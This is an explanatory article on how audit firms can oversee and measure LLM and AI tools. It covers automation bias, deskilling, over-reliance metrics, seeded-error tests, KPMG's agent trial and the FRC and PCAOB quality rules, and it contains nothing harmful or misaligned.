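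Adding more stops doesn't always help, because someone who has to approve 40 steps in an afternoon will probably start approving them without reading. In the FRC's contract-review example, the LLM avoids this by flagging a contract for human judgement only when it has low confidence in how to apply its criteria. The firm tests the flagging by including intentionally ambiguous contracts. But the FRC also warns that these tools can sound confident when they are wrong, and an LLM that misreads a guarantee with high confidence won't flag it. For material items, the firm needs some fixed stops that apply regardless of the LLM's confidence.

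### Does a feeling of control improve decisions?

Giving people some control over a tool can also get them to accept it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose whether to use a statistical model. People were far more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference how much they could adjust them. Their predictions improved because the model was better than they were. With a worse model, the same design would presumably have hurt their predictions.

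*Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examines how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI in the setting of a fair-value estimate, which is an estimate of what an asset would sell for. It also covers perceived control and locus of control, meaning how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. Knowing what affects reliance is useful because auditors can discount sound AI evidence when it contradicts a client, but greater reliance improves an audit only when the AI's evidence is sound.

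An auditor can feel in control of a figure even when the tool allows only small changes to it. Suppose the wholesaler's tool lets the auditor move any loss rate by up to five percentage points. The evidence supports a rate of 80% for the housebuilder, but the tool proposes 40%. The auditor raises it to 45%, feels that the figure is now partly theirs, and signs. Letting the auditor choose the assumptions before the calculation carries a different risk, because they can pick assumptions that produce the client's figure.

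The feeling still has some value, though. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who did have a choice. A partner should consider this when holding a senior responsible for accepting a tool's output. A senior who had no realistic alternative may not feel that the decision was theirs, and that would be reasonable.

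To find out what effect a control has, a firm can give it to some auditors and not others, then compare the two groups' accuracy when the tool is right and when it is wrong. If auditors with the control accept the tool's output more often in both situations, the control is making them more comfortable with the tool without helping them recognize its errors.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

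In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people can't reliably provide this oversight, since they tend to follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm. In his view, this creates a false sense of security and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to those who operate it.

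Much of this applies to auditing. If someone at an approval meeting reports that a tool wrongly clears 10% of doubtful debts, a colleague may reply that a senior reviews every one. That reply will change the discussion considerably, but if seniors catch half the mistakes, 5% of doubtful debts will still be wrongly cleared. When one of them causes a bad audit, the working papers will show a senior's name beside it.

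Other researchers accept that oversight often fails but think it can be designed to work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively.

- Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or its results.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, the system and the effects of stepping in.
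- Self-control is the capacity to direct one's own attention and actions.
- Fitting intentions are a genuine wish to do the job properly.

An audit firm can support all four conditions for effective oversight. Auditors have causal power when they have the authority to overrule the tool and their decision takes effect. Independent information and competence give them epistemic access, and enough time helps with self-control. Fitting intentions are harder to secure, because an auditor who meets the other three conditions may still want to keep the client happy and close the file. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely. In an audit, the partner probably influences intentions more than the tool's interface does, for example by praising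 staff who find the tool's mistakes, which encourages their colleagues to look for more.

This reply is persuasive about what oversight could be, but a list of conditions doesn't show that a particular reviewer catches errors. Even with Buçinca's thoughtful forcing designs, people followed wrong advice on the ingredient nearly half the time. Green accepts that better design may help, but he mainly wants organisations to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system. An audit firm can do this by testing its reviewers along with the tool. Until it has, it should decide whether to approve the tool on the assumption that the review catches no errors.

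### What happens to skill

These safeguards all depend on auditors being able to do the work themselves. The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as an organisational risk, but leaves it outside the scope of its guidance, which deals with audit quality on individual engagements. That risk is hard to separate from audit quality, because human review is one of the FRC's four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output. Daniel Clark of ICAEW links automation bias to what will happen to professional judgement "in the long term".

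Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton's 1998 theory of technology dominance holds that people with more expertise in a task rely less on an intelligent system. People rely on it more when the task is complex, when they know the system well, and when it works the way they think. The theory also predicts that reliance leads to deskilling over time, because experienced people lose knowledge they no longer use and new people never gain it.

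Sutton and colleagues revised the theory in 2023 to explain in more detail how three causes combine: the user's expertise, the context (such as how repetitive the task is) and the system's design (such as how transparent or restrictive it is). Under the revised theory, heavy use of opaque systems should do the most damage. Related research by Arnold and colleagues suggests that designers can reduce deskilling by matching explanations to what the user already knows.

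Seethamraju and Hecimovic used the theory to frame their interviews. They did not observe a loss of competence, which they attribute partly to how new AI still is in auditing, but several people they interviewed worried that early-career auditors would lose interest in routine work. One partner said auditors would lose experience of whichever work AI took over, whether manual jobs or high-judgement tasks. The same partner thought the skills for repetitive work could become obsolete without much harm, since juniors were learning so many technical skills anyway.

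That optimism deserves some caution. Half of the 14 interviewees were partners, whose firms have invested heavily in these tools, and only one was titled simply "auditor". Interviews are also a poor way to detect deskilling. In an earlier study that Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite, junior auditors using a restrictive system thought they were better auditors because it made their tasks easy to complete.

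Researchers have begun to measure the effect in other professions. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4% in colonoscopies performed without AI. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. But this is the kind of fall the theory predicts, and it occurred among doctors who were already skilled.

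In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. Some of the developers with the assistant still learned well, usually because they asked it to explain things instead of only having it write the code.

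People can also absorb a tool's mistakes. In earlier work by Vicente and Matute, people who had used a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked alone. In their new experiments, participants classified 60 samples with an AI and then 25 more without it, and warnings reduced this effect. An auditor who spends three years with a tool that underrates lapsed guarantees may come to underrate them too. If so, a view the auditor records before seeing the tool's output would look independent but contain the same mistake.

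None of these studies measured auditors over several years, so nobody knows which skills would fade or how quickly. Some losses wouldn't matter. Few people regret that auditors no longer add up ledgers by hand. The skills worth protecting are the ones an auditor needs to notice that the tool is wrong. A junior can't doubt a drafted memo about the housebuilder without knowing what a healthy customer's payment record looks like, and juniors usually learn that by reading a lot of these records.

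For junior auditors, this suggests doing part of the work unaided before seeing the tool's results for the same items. In a hypothetical case, a junior tests 30 of 150 sales by hand, which takes six hours at 12 minutes each, and then compares the answers with the tool's. A manager reviews every difference with the junior. The junior gets quick feedback, which auditors rarely receive, and the firm may find some of the tool's errors. The six hours need their own budget line, or the first team to run late will skip them. Experienced auditors need some unaided work too, since the doctors in Poland had years of practice.

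## Measuring whether the tool improves auditors' decisions

When a manager compares a junior's 30 hand-tested sales with the tool's results and works out which was right each time, the firm learns how accurate the junior and the tool each are alone. It doesn't learn how accurate auditors are when they can see the tool's answer. The firm can't calculate that from the other two figures, so it has to test auditors while they use the tool.

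### A test on 1,000 contracts

In an invented example, a tool reads customer contracts and answers yes or no to whether each one contains an obligation that the company has wrongly left out of its accounts. The firm takes 1,000 old contracts for which specialists have already agreed the answer. Auditors review them with the tool and accept or reject each of its answers. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting the tool's answer always either corrects a mistake or introduces one.

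| | Auditors accept | Auditors reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 893 | 47 | 940 |
| Tool wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 938 | 62 | 1,000 |

Over-reliance and under-reliance can now be measured as rates.

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 45 ÷ 60 = 75%

under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs = 47 ÷ 940 = 5%

joint accuracy = (893 + 15) ÷ 1,000 = 90.8%

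Auditors are right 88% of the time without the tool and 90.8% of the time with it, an improvement of 2.8 percentage points. The tool alone is right 94% of the time, so the auditors' changes to its answers reduced accuracy by 3.2 points.

The auditors overrode 62 of the tool's outputs, or 6.2%. Only 15 of these overrides corrected a mistake, and the other 47 introduced one. If overrides were as likely to help as to harm, a split this lopsided would happen less than once in 10,000 tests. A manager who saw only the override rate might think it healthy, because it is close to the tool's 6% error rate, and assume that the auditors had overridden roughly the same contracts that the tool got wrong.

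The over-reliance rate is less certain than the others because it comes from only 60 wrong outputs. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a percentage and works reasonably well with small samples. For a measured share p from n cases, the 95% interval uses z = 1.96:

[ p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n² ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z² ÷ n )

With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the interval is about 63% to 84%. The interval for under-reliance, with 940 cases, is about 4% to 7%. A more accurate tool makes over-reliance harder to measure, since one that is right 99% of the time would give the firm only ten wrong outputs in 1,000.

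The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. If ten auditors each took 100 contracts and two of them accepted nearly everything, the interval understates the true uncertainty. The firm should probably talk to those two auditors before it redesigns the tool.

### How many of the mistakes did the tool cause?

Auditors who accepted a wrong output might have made the same mistake without it, as might the participants in the face-judging study. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Max Schemmer and colleagues account for this by recording each person's answer before showing them the AI's. They then count how often people who were wrong follow correct advice, and how often people who were right resist incorrect advice.

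Suppose the auditors in the contract test recorded a first answer, and the 88% comes from those answers.

| Contracts | First answers right | Final answers right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right (940) | 856 | 893 | +37 |
| Tool wrong (60) | 24 | 15 | −9 |
| All (1,000) | 880 | 908 | +28 |

Of the 45 wrong outputs that auditors accepted, 36 matched a mistake they had already made. In the other nine cases, they gave up a right answer.

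The auditors switched to the tool's answer on 37 of the 84 contracts where they had been wrong and the tool right (44%), and on 9 of the 24 where they had been right and the tool wrong (38%). So they were about as willing to follow the tool when it was wrong as when it was right, although with only 24 cases the 38% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 57%. The tool helped mainly because it was usually right when it disagreed with them. Training auditors to trust the tool more would raise accuracy on this test without teaching them to recognise a bad answer.

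Recording an answer before seeing the tool's can change how people use the tool. If auditors won't record one first in ordinary work, the firm should also test some who see the tool's answer from the start, and compare them with a separate group who never see it.

Estimates need a different measure because auditors can move part of the way towards a tool's figure. Psychologists use the weight of advice:

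weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

In the invented audit of the tile wholesaler, a senior expects an 80% loss on the housebuilder's debt, sees the tool's estimate of 40% and settles on 60%. The weight given to the tool's estimate is (60 − 80) ÷ (40 − 80) = 0.5, meaning the senior moved halfway towards it. This measures the tool's influence. Only the housebuilder's later payments can show whether the change was sensible, and even then a single debt is weak evidence.

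A firm can instead use several hundred old debts whose outcomes it knows. But an LLM's training data may include those outcomes. If the data include news of a customer's collapse in 2024, the tool may seem better at predicting losses in the 2023 accounts than it is. The firm should use cases resolved after the model's training cutoff, or cases involving private companies that the press never covered.

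### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Joint accuracy counts every mistake equally. In the contract test, a false alarm might give an auditor two hours of unnecessary reading, while a missed obligation could leave the accounts materially wrong.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 contracts contain an omitted obligation. The tool's 60 mistakes are 40 missed omissions and 20 false alarms. Two invented teams use the tool, and both produce exactly the totals given earlier. Team A mostly overrides the tool to raise concerns that it did not, while Team B mostly overrides it to dismiss concerns that it raised. In the last column, a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm.

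| | Obligations missed | False alarms | All mistakes | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors alone | 50 | 70 | 120 | 570 |
| Tool alone | 40 | 20 | 60 | 420 |
| Team A with the tool | 33 | 59 | 92 | 389 |
| Team B with the tool | 67 | 25 | 92 | 695 |

Both teams have 75% over-reliance, 5% under-reliance and 90.8% accuracy, and both teams' overrides produced more mistakes than they corrected. But Team A's overrides were worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as harmful as a false alarm, whereas Team B would have done better without the tool. Team B is also the more worrying possibility in practice, because auditors in the loan-loss experiment gave less weight to an AI that contradicted the client.

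A firm therefore has to report the two kinds of mistake separately. It should decide how much weight to give each kind before the test, because after the test someone who wants the tool approved can nearly always find a weight that favours it. Where the contracts differ greatly in size, adding up the pounds missed is more informative than counting contracts.

### People and AI together in other fields

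*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

The average combines very different results. People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but they usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were also more common in decision tasks than in creative ones, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The contract test involves a decision task and a tool that is more accurate than its users, both of which were associated with losses.

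This result comes mostly from AI systems that predate today's LLMs, and the experiments covered very different tasks. Later trials with doctors had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In the team's 2025 trial of 92 doctors making decisions about patient care, using GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone.

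Changing how people and software divide the work may help more than asking a person to check every answer. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists, and did 44% fewer readings.

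None of these studies involved auditors. But as models improve, more audit tasks will probably resemble those where the AI did better alone, so a firm can't assume that adding a reviewer makes the result more accurate. An auditor still has good reasons to review the output, such as catching kinds of mistakes that the test didn't include.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that a tester deliberately puts in test material to see whether reviewers catch it. For the wholesaler, a tester could add a sentence to a copy of the tool's memo saying that the housebuilder paid £120,000 in January, when the bank statements show no such payment. The tester then gives the memo and the statements to a manager for an ordinary review, keeping the altered copy separate from the real audit file.

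Testers can make up for a shortage of wrong outputs by seeding errors. If reviewers miss 150 of 200 seeded errors, the miss rate is again 75%, but the interval narrows to about 69% to 80%. The right answers are also not in dispute, because the testers know what they changed.

Testers can only plant mistakes they think of, so it is better to use mistakes the tool has really made. The set should include omissions, which are harder to catch. An auditor can easily check an invented payment against a bank statement, but a memo that leaves out a housebuilder's parent company gives the auditor nothing to check.

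Reviewers may also become unusually alert when mistakes are common. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this effect with simulated baggage screening in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People missed the object they were looking for 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, but 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1% of them. A test in which every fifth memo is wrong could therefore make reviewers look much better than they are. Putting errors in one memo in twenty is more realistic, but the firm then needs 4,000 memos to include 200 errors.

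### Blind comparisons and parallel runs

Some audit work has no agreed answer, so the firm can't test auditors on it with planted errors. It can run a blind comparison instead, giving the same case to two randomly chosen groups of auditors, one with the tool and one without. Experienced partners then grade the conclusions without knowing which group wrote them.

Blind grading removes any prejudice for or against the tool, as long as the graders can't identify its prose. LLMs tend to write in a recognisable style, so someone should put both sets of conclusions into the same format first. Graders may also reward a fluent memo over a correct one, and they can miss a fact that both groups left out unless they have a list of the facts a good answer must deal with.

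A parallel run tests the tool on a live audit while the team does all the usual work and relies only on that work. The FRC describes a similar practice for tools that a firm releases to a few teams before full certification. Those teams often perform the alternative procedures alongside the AI-enabled one.

The two sets of results can even give a rough estimate of what both missed. In an invented case, the usual team finds 20 problems, the tool finds 24, and 16 appear on both lists. The tool found 16 of the team's 20, or 80%. If it finds 80% of all problems, its 24 imply a total of 30:

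estimated total = 20 × 24 ÷ 16 = 30

Together they found 28 problems, so about two remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that a problem found one way is no more likely to be found the other way. In an audit, both lists probably contain the obvious problems, so the number missed is likely to be higher than two.

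Parallel runs are also expensive, and firms tend to give them to enthusiastic teams with extra support. The two teams have to keep their findings separate until the end. If the usual team hears in March that the tool has flagged the housebuilder and then flags it too in April, the second finding no longer counts as independent.

### KPMG's parallel audit

In 2026, KPMG tested more than 100 agents in a parallel run on an unnamed FTSE 250 company, in a trial code-named Project Exponential. According to The Irish Times, a team built the agents in four months. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions, and a partner signed off the experimental audit.

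KPMG itself reported how well this went. Cath Burnet, its UK head of audit, said the AI went "so much deeper" than the regular team in several cases. She also said a human had to intervene in one area after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG deserves credit for mentioning a failure, but outsiders can't tell from one reported intervention how many mistakes the agents made or how many the staff noticed.

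To assess the trial, an outsider would need several measurements:

- the problems each team found, how many both found, how large they were, and how many of the agents' concerns came to nothing
- how many of the agents' draft conclusions staff changed, and how often the change was right
- blind ratings of both teams' questions, with a note of which answers led to different audit work
- the share of seeded errors that staff caught in the agents' conclusions
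- the hours each audit took, by grade of staff, with the four months of building shown separately

KPMG may already hold some of this. Burnet said the system records the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters and timestamps. Those records should show what the agents read, but the firm would also need to know what the staff read before they agreed.

Audit hours will probably get the most attention, since KPMG sees "clear time-saving opportunities" and its international arm has negotiated a lower fee for its own audit by arguing that AI will make the work cheaper. Hours are also much easier to measure than missed misstatements.

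KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits. Even if the agents missed nothing material in all 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Most large companies' accounts probably contain no material misstatement by the time the auditor signs, so a system that approved everything would also do well. Deliberately planting errors for the agents to find would make those 20 audits a much harder test.

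### What the quality rules require

The rules on measuring tools apply to the firm as a whole more than to each audit. *International Standard on Quality Management 1* (ISQM 1), from the IAASB, requires firms to set quality objectives, identify the risks to meeting them, respond to those risks and monitor whether the responses work. The UK version requires the objectives to cover how the firm obtains or develops, implements, maintains and uses technology. Neither version sets a minimum accuracy for tools or a maximum rate of over-reliance on them.

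The American equivalent, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the PCAOB (2025) postponed it by a year. The PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments in September 2026 without changing that date. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved them on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. Prickett (2026), in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*, confirms the start date.

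The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* requires a firm to assess its quality risks every year, considering factors such as its own resources and those from outside providers. The firm must assess each risk as if no safeguards were in place, then design responses that reduce the risk to an appropriately low level. For the contract tool, the firm would start with the 60 wrong answers and then examine what its reviewers do about them.

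Under the September amendments, a firm that has several responses to the same risk can consider the others when deciding whether a weakness in one is a deficiency in its system. A firm could therefore argue that human review compensates for a poorly tested tool. That argument would be weak in the contract test, where reviewers caught only 15 of the 60 mistakes, but nobody would know this without measuring how many mistakes reviewers catch.

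Under the other amendment, a firm that finds a deficiency on one audit has to look for similar ones elsewhere only if the first led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This is reasonable for one person's slip, but a tool may have repeated the same mistake on hundreds of audits. A firm would therefore be wise to check other audits even when a reviewer caught the tool's first mistake.

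### What six firms measured

The FRC's June 2025 review examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify automated tools. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended and gave reliable output, for example by comparing actual and expected results. But none had formal monitoring to quantify how tools affected audit quality. The firms mainly monitored the more widely used tools, mostly by counting how many teams used them, typically for licensing.

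The review states that the firms "generally" had no key performance indicators for tool usage and monitoring. It doesn't give the number of firms without them, and press reports differ on it. One firm did report usage against targets, but it measured how often auditors used certain tools, which would count the 45 accepted mistakes in the contract test as successes.

Certification also had gaps. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their certification forms, while others left them to training and guidance. Some older tools had never gone through formal certification. Some firms piloted tools on lower-risk audits before deploying them more widely, which is prudent but means the first results may come from the easiest cases.

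The firms usually recertified a tool only after a change or update, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice when one was needed. One firm required recertification at least every three years. Two asked the people in charge of tools to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed.

All this describes practice in 2024, when the FRC collected its evidence. Generative AI at the six firms was then limited to aids such as chatbots, though the firms were already planning changes to certification for AI. The FRC's 2026 guidance goes further by suggesting that firms test for known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It also gives reasons to recertify a tool, including observed problems, revised standards, the passage of time and a new use, such as feeding contracts into a tool certified to summarise board minutes. It suggests monitoring patterns of failure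 and how they affect audit quality. These suggestions leave firms to decide what to count.

In December 2026 the FRC published two further papers on quality management. Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*, reports that one gives examples of policies and controls for each stage of an audit, and the other covers how to design monitoring, including its purpose, timing, population, performance and evaluation. This guidance better explains how to monitor, but it isn't evidence that the six firms now measure how their tools affect auditors' decisions.

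Good internal measurement matters more in the UK now because the FRC focuses its supervision on firms' own quality systems. Board Agenda reported that the change would begin in April 2026, with a phased first year for the twelve largest firms.

### Monitoring after approval

The five headings in the FRC's monitoring paper work well for a tool. This plan for the contract tool is invented.

| Heading | Entry for the contract tool |
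|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether auditors still catch the tool's mistakes |
| Timing | Every quarter, and before any update goes live |
| Population | Every contract the tool has answered, including those nobody overrode |
| Performance | A specialist who can't see the tool's answer or the auditor's reads 200 chosen at random |
| Evaluation | Missed obligations, false alarms, over-reliance and under-reliance, against limits set in advance |

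The most important choice is which decisions to recheck. A firm that rechecks only overrides would find the 47 bad overrides in the original test but miss all 45 mistakes that auditors accepted.

If the tool is still right 94% of the time, it will be wrong on about 12 of the 200 contracts. That is too few errors to measure over-reliance each quarter, so the firm should combine the results over a year or more, and use seeded errors if it needs an answer sooner.

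The firm can check updates with less work by running the new version on the original 1,000 contracts, as long as nobody has used them to improve the tool. A new version that is right on 945 contracts instead of 940 may have corrected 25 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make its users' decisions less accurate, because they have learned when to distrust the old version. The firm should therefore show auditors the 20 new mistakes before it releases the update.

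## Deciding whether to approve, restrict or refuse the tool

Tests of a tool usually give mixed results. A contract tool may read every contract, explain its answers badly and still help auditors catch more errors than they would alone. Someone at the firm has to use these results to decide whether to approve the tool for a particular job, approve it with limits, or refuse it.

### How sure the auditor needs to be

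The FRC's 2026 guidance frames this decision as a matter of "appropriate confidence" in the quality of an output. The firm first considers how auditors will use the output. If they only use it to decide which document to read first, a mistake wastes a little of their time. If they rely on it as audit evidence, they also have to judge how much evidence it provides and how good that evidence is. For example, even a perfectly accurate summary of a customer's promise to pay doesn't show that the customer can pay.

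The firm then gets the confidence it needs from design, certification, staff education and human review. More of one can partly make up for less of another, though the FRC suggests some of each may be appropriate for every tool.

The firm approves a tool only for a specific use. A broad definition of that use means fewer approvals but more testing for each. "Reading contracts" would need tests on leases, loans and sales in several industries, while "finding refund terms in sales contracts" would need far fewer. A narrow definition also makes misuse easier to spot. This matters because, as the FRC's factsheet on the guidance points out, a tool designed for one task may produce plausible-looking output for another.

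### Board minutes, which the auditor still reads

Auditors read a company's board minutes to understand the business and look for signs of risk. In the FRC's first worked example, an LLM summarises each meeting, identifies themes across meetings that no single set of minutes would show, and then combines the results. Each step has its own prompt, which reduces the risk that the model omits or distorts information. Specialists write the prompts, and an auditor who wants to change one can consult a central team. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and rewrites some prompts after early tests show mistakes.

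The auditor still has to read the minutes. They read the cited passages more closely where the summary conflicts with what they knew about the company or affects their assessment of risk.

The summary is still useful because it can show the auditor which parts of the minutes to read more carefully. It might also connect a director's worry about a lender in March with the sale of a warehouse in October. But the firm in the example doesn't trust the summary to replace reading the minutes. The firm considers a more complex system with a lighter review, and decides that current models may not be consistent enough and that having a person read the minutes is the more efficient way to get the confidence it needs.

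That choice also affects the standard the tool has to meet. Because someone reads the minutes, the firm can approve the tool even though it makes some mistakes in testing. If auditors in a hurry start reading only the summary, the firm will be using the tool in a way it would not have approved.

### Contract review, where nobody checks each classification

Auditors test some of a company's sales contracts to see whether it has recorded its revenue correctly. In the FRC's second example, an LLM extracts terms that may indicate risk from every contract. The tool uses these to score each contract, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold in detail. The auditor also checks whether the selection fits their understanding of the company and answers any questions the LLM escalates, but doesn't review each classification.

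This can be acceptable because the evidence about revenue comes from the detailed testing, not from the score. An auditor who tests a contract with a wrongly high score will find nothing wrong and lose some time. The tool will miss some risky contracts, but so do auditors when they pick the contracts themselves, which is the usual alternative. Because specialists set the prompts and nobody corrects individual classifications, the tool's accuracy in central tests is a good guide to its accuracy on real audits.

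To set the threshold, the firm first decides how much assurance it needs about revenue and how much its other procedures provide. This procedure must supply the rest. Because the firm knows what testing auditors will do on each selected contract, it can then judge how good the selection has to be.

Suppose, in an invented test, that 100 of 2,000 contracts each overstate revenue by £30,000.

| Threshold | Contracts selected | Errors among them | Errors left behind | Value left behind |
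|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 | 200 | 80 | 20 | £600,000 |
| Score of 50 | 400 | 92 | 8 | £240,000 |

If materiality is £500,000, the higher threshold leaves a material misstatement that another procedure would have to detect. The lower threshold reduces the amount to well below materiality but doubles the number of contracts to test.

The tool's weak point is that it can give a risky contract a low score. The auditor then does no further work on that contract, so is unlikely to discover the error. The contract may have scored low because its refund terms are in a side letter that nobody uploaded, or because the specialists gave an indicator too little weight. Such errors tend to come in groups. For example, if one sales office regularly uses side letters, all its contracts may look safe.

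Testing the high-scoring contracts doesn't close this gap. Under ISA 500, when auditors pick specific items instead of drawing a representative sample, the results provide no evidence about the other items. Although the FRC calls the selected contracts a sample, finding no problems in 200 high-scoring contracts doesn't show that the other 1,800 have none.

The FRC's main safeguard here is training auditors to look for signs that the other contracts are riskier than expected while they test the selected ones. The firm in the example recognises that some auditors may wrongly believe they have no responsibility for contracts with low scores. Daniel Clark told ICAEW that he finds misuse a particularly tricky risk, because staff need to learn to apply judgement and scepticism to AI outputs as well as to use the software. But even a well-trained auditor is unlikely to discover one office's side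 letters by reading another office's contracts.

As with low-ranked alerts, it would be safer to also test a random sample of low-scoring contracts and to pool the results from many audits. The firm can also add rules that don't depend on the LLM, such as testing every contract above a certain value. In the FRC's 2025 example on journals, a firm's AI model flags entries that are unusual for the company, so it could miss entries that the company always posts to odd accounts. The firm therefore runs a separate rule that looks for unusual pairs of accounts.

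### Which failures a firm can make good

One safeguard can replace another only if it would catch the same mistakes. Random checks of low-scoring contracts can compensate for a mediocre scoring model because they don't rely on the score. A manager's review, however, can't compensate for a hidden document in the prompt if the manager sees only the resulting output.

| Failure | What can make it good | When to refuse the use |
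|---|---|---|
| The tool skipped some records | Loading them, or testing them another way | Nobody can find out which records it skipped |
| Undisclosed material shaped the output | Removing the material and running the tool again | The firm can't see or remove it, and auditors would rely on the output for a material judgement |
| The auditor can't trace the conclusion | Other evidence that supports the conclusion by itself | The output would be the main evidence |
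| An override changes nothing in the audit | A repair, followed by a new test | The fault remains |
| Auditors miss more errors with the tool than without it | Using it for an earlier step, such as flagging | They still miss more |

Instead of approving or refusing a tool outright, a firm can restrict who uses it, what they use it for and which prompts they use. The FRC lists circumstances that may call for tighter control, including results that change when the prompt changes slightly, tests that covered only a few uses, and pilot teams that used the tool wrongly. Another is that reviewers may not reliably catch the tool's mistakes. In that case, adding reviewers won't help much, and the firm should limit the tool to uses where a mistake does less harm.

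According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, a guide to managing tools before deployment should appear in January or February 2027, and one on monitoring them after deployment in July or August. Neither guide will add requirements, so a firm need not delay its decision until they appear.

### Must the auditor know how the tool reached its answer?

Both sides of the dispute over opaque tools accept that the auditor remains responsible, but they disagree over whether someone can take responsibility for a conclusion they cannot trace.

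Some people argue that auditors own a conclusion only if they can defend it. An auditor who knows only that a tool has been right 95% of the time can't explain why it is right in a particular case. If the finance director produces a new guarantee, the auditor can't tell whether the tool has already allowed for it or how much it should change the conclusion. The NFRA staff tell auditors to evaluate the logic behind a tool's risk scores as well as the scores.

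A tool can also test well despite having learned a dangerous rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. But using the system to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers found the rule because they could read one of their models. They decided not to use a more accurate neural network on patients, partly because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

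The same thing could happen in an audit. Suppose a contract tool learns from past audits that a troubled division's contracts are safe. They were safe only because auditors read them closely and management corrected the errors before publishing the accounts. The tool would do well in every test on past audits, and then auditors would stop reading the contracts that most needed close reading.

The case for relying on tested performance is that auditors already use things they can't see inside. An auditor checking a client's stock of scrap metal can trust a scale without understanding its circuits, because someone has calibrated it against known weights. Experienced people are opaque too. A partner may sense that a debt is bad before being able to say why, and the reason they later give may not be the real one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher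 Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He argues that when people understand causes poorly, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. A firm that insisted on tools whose reasoning it could trace might also choose one that misses more misstatements, which would leave investors worse off.

A good record is a strong reason to rely on an instrument like a scale, but a weaker reason to rely on a tool that makes estimates. A scale that weighs copper correctly will weigh tin correctly, but a tool that judged bad debts well in three good years may fail in a recession. If a tool makes no serious mistakes in 299 independent tests, the firm can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, but only on cases like those tested. A good record isn't enough for human experts either, because ISA 620,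 the standard on using an expert's work, requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's significant assumptions and methods.

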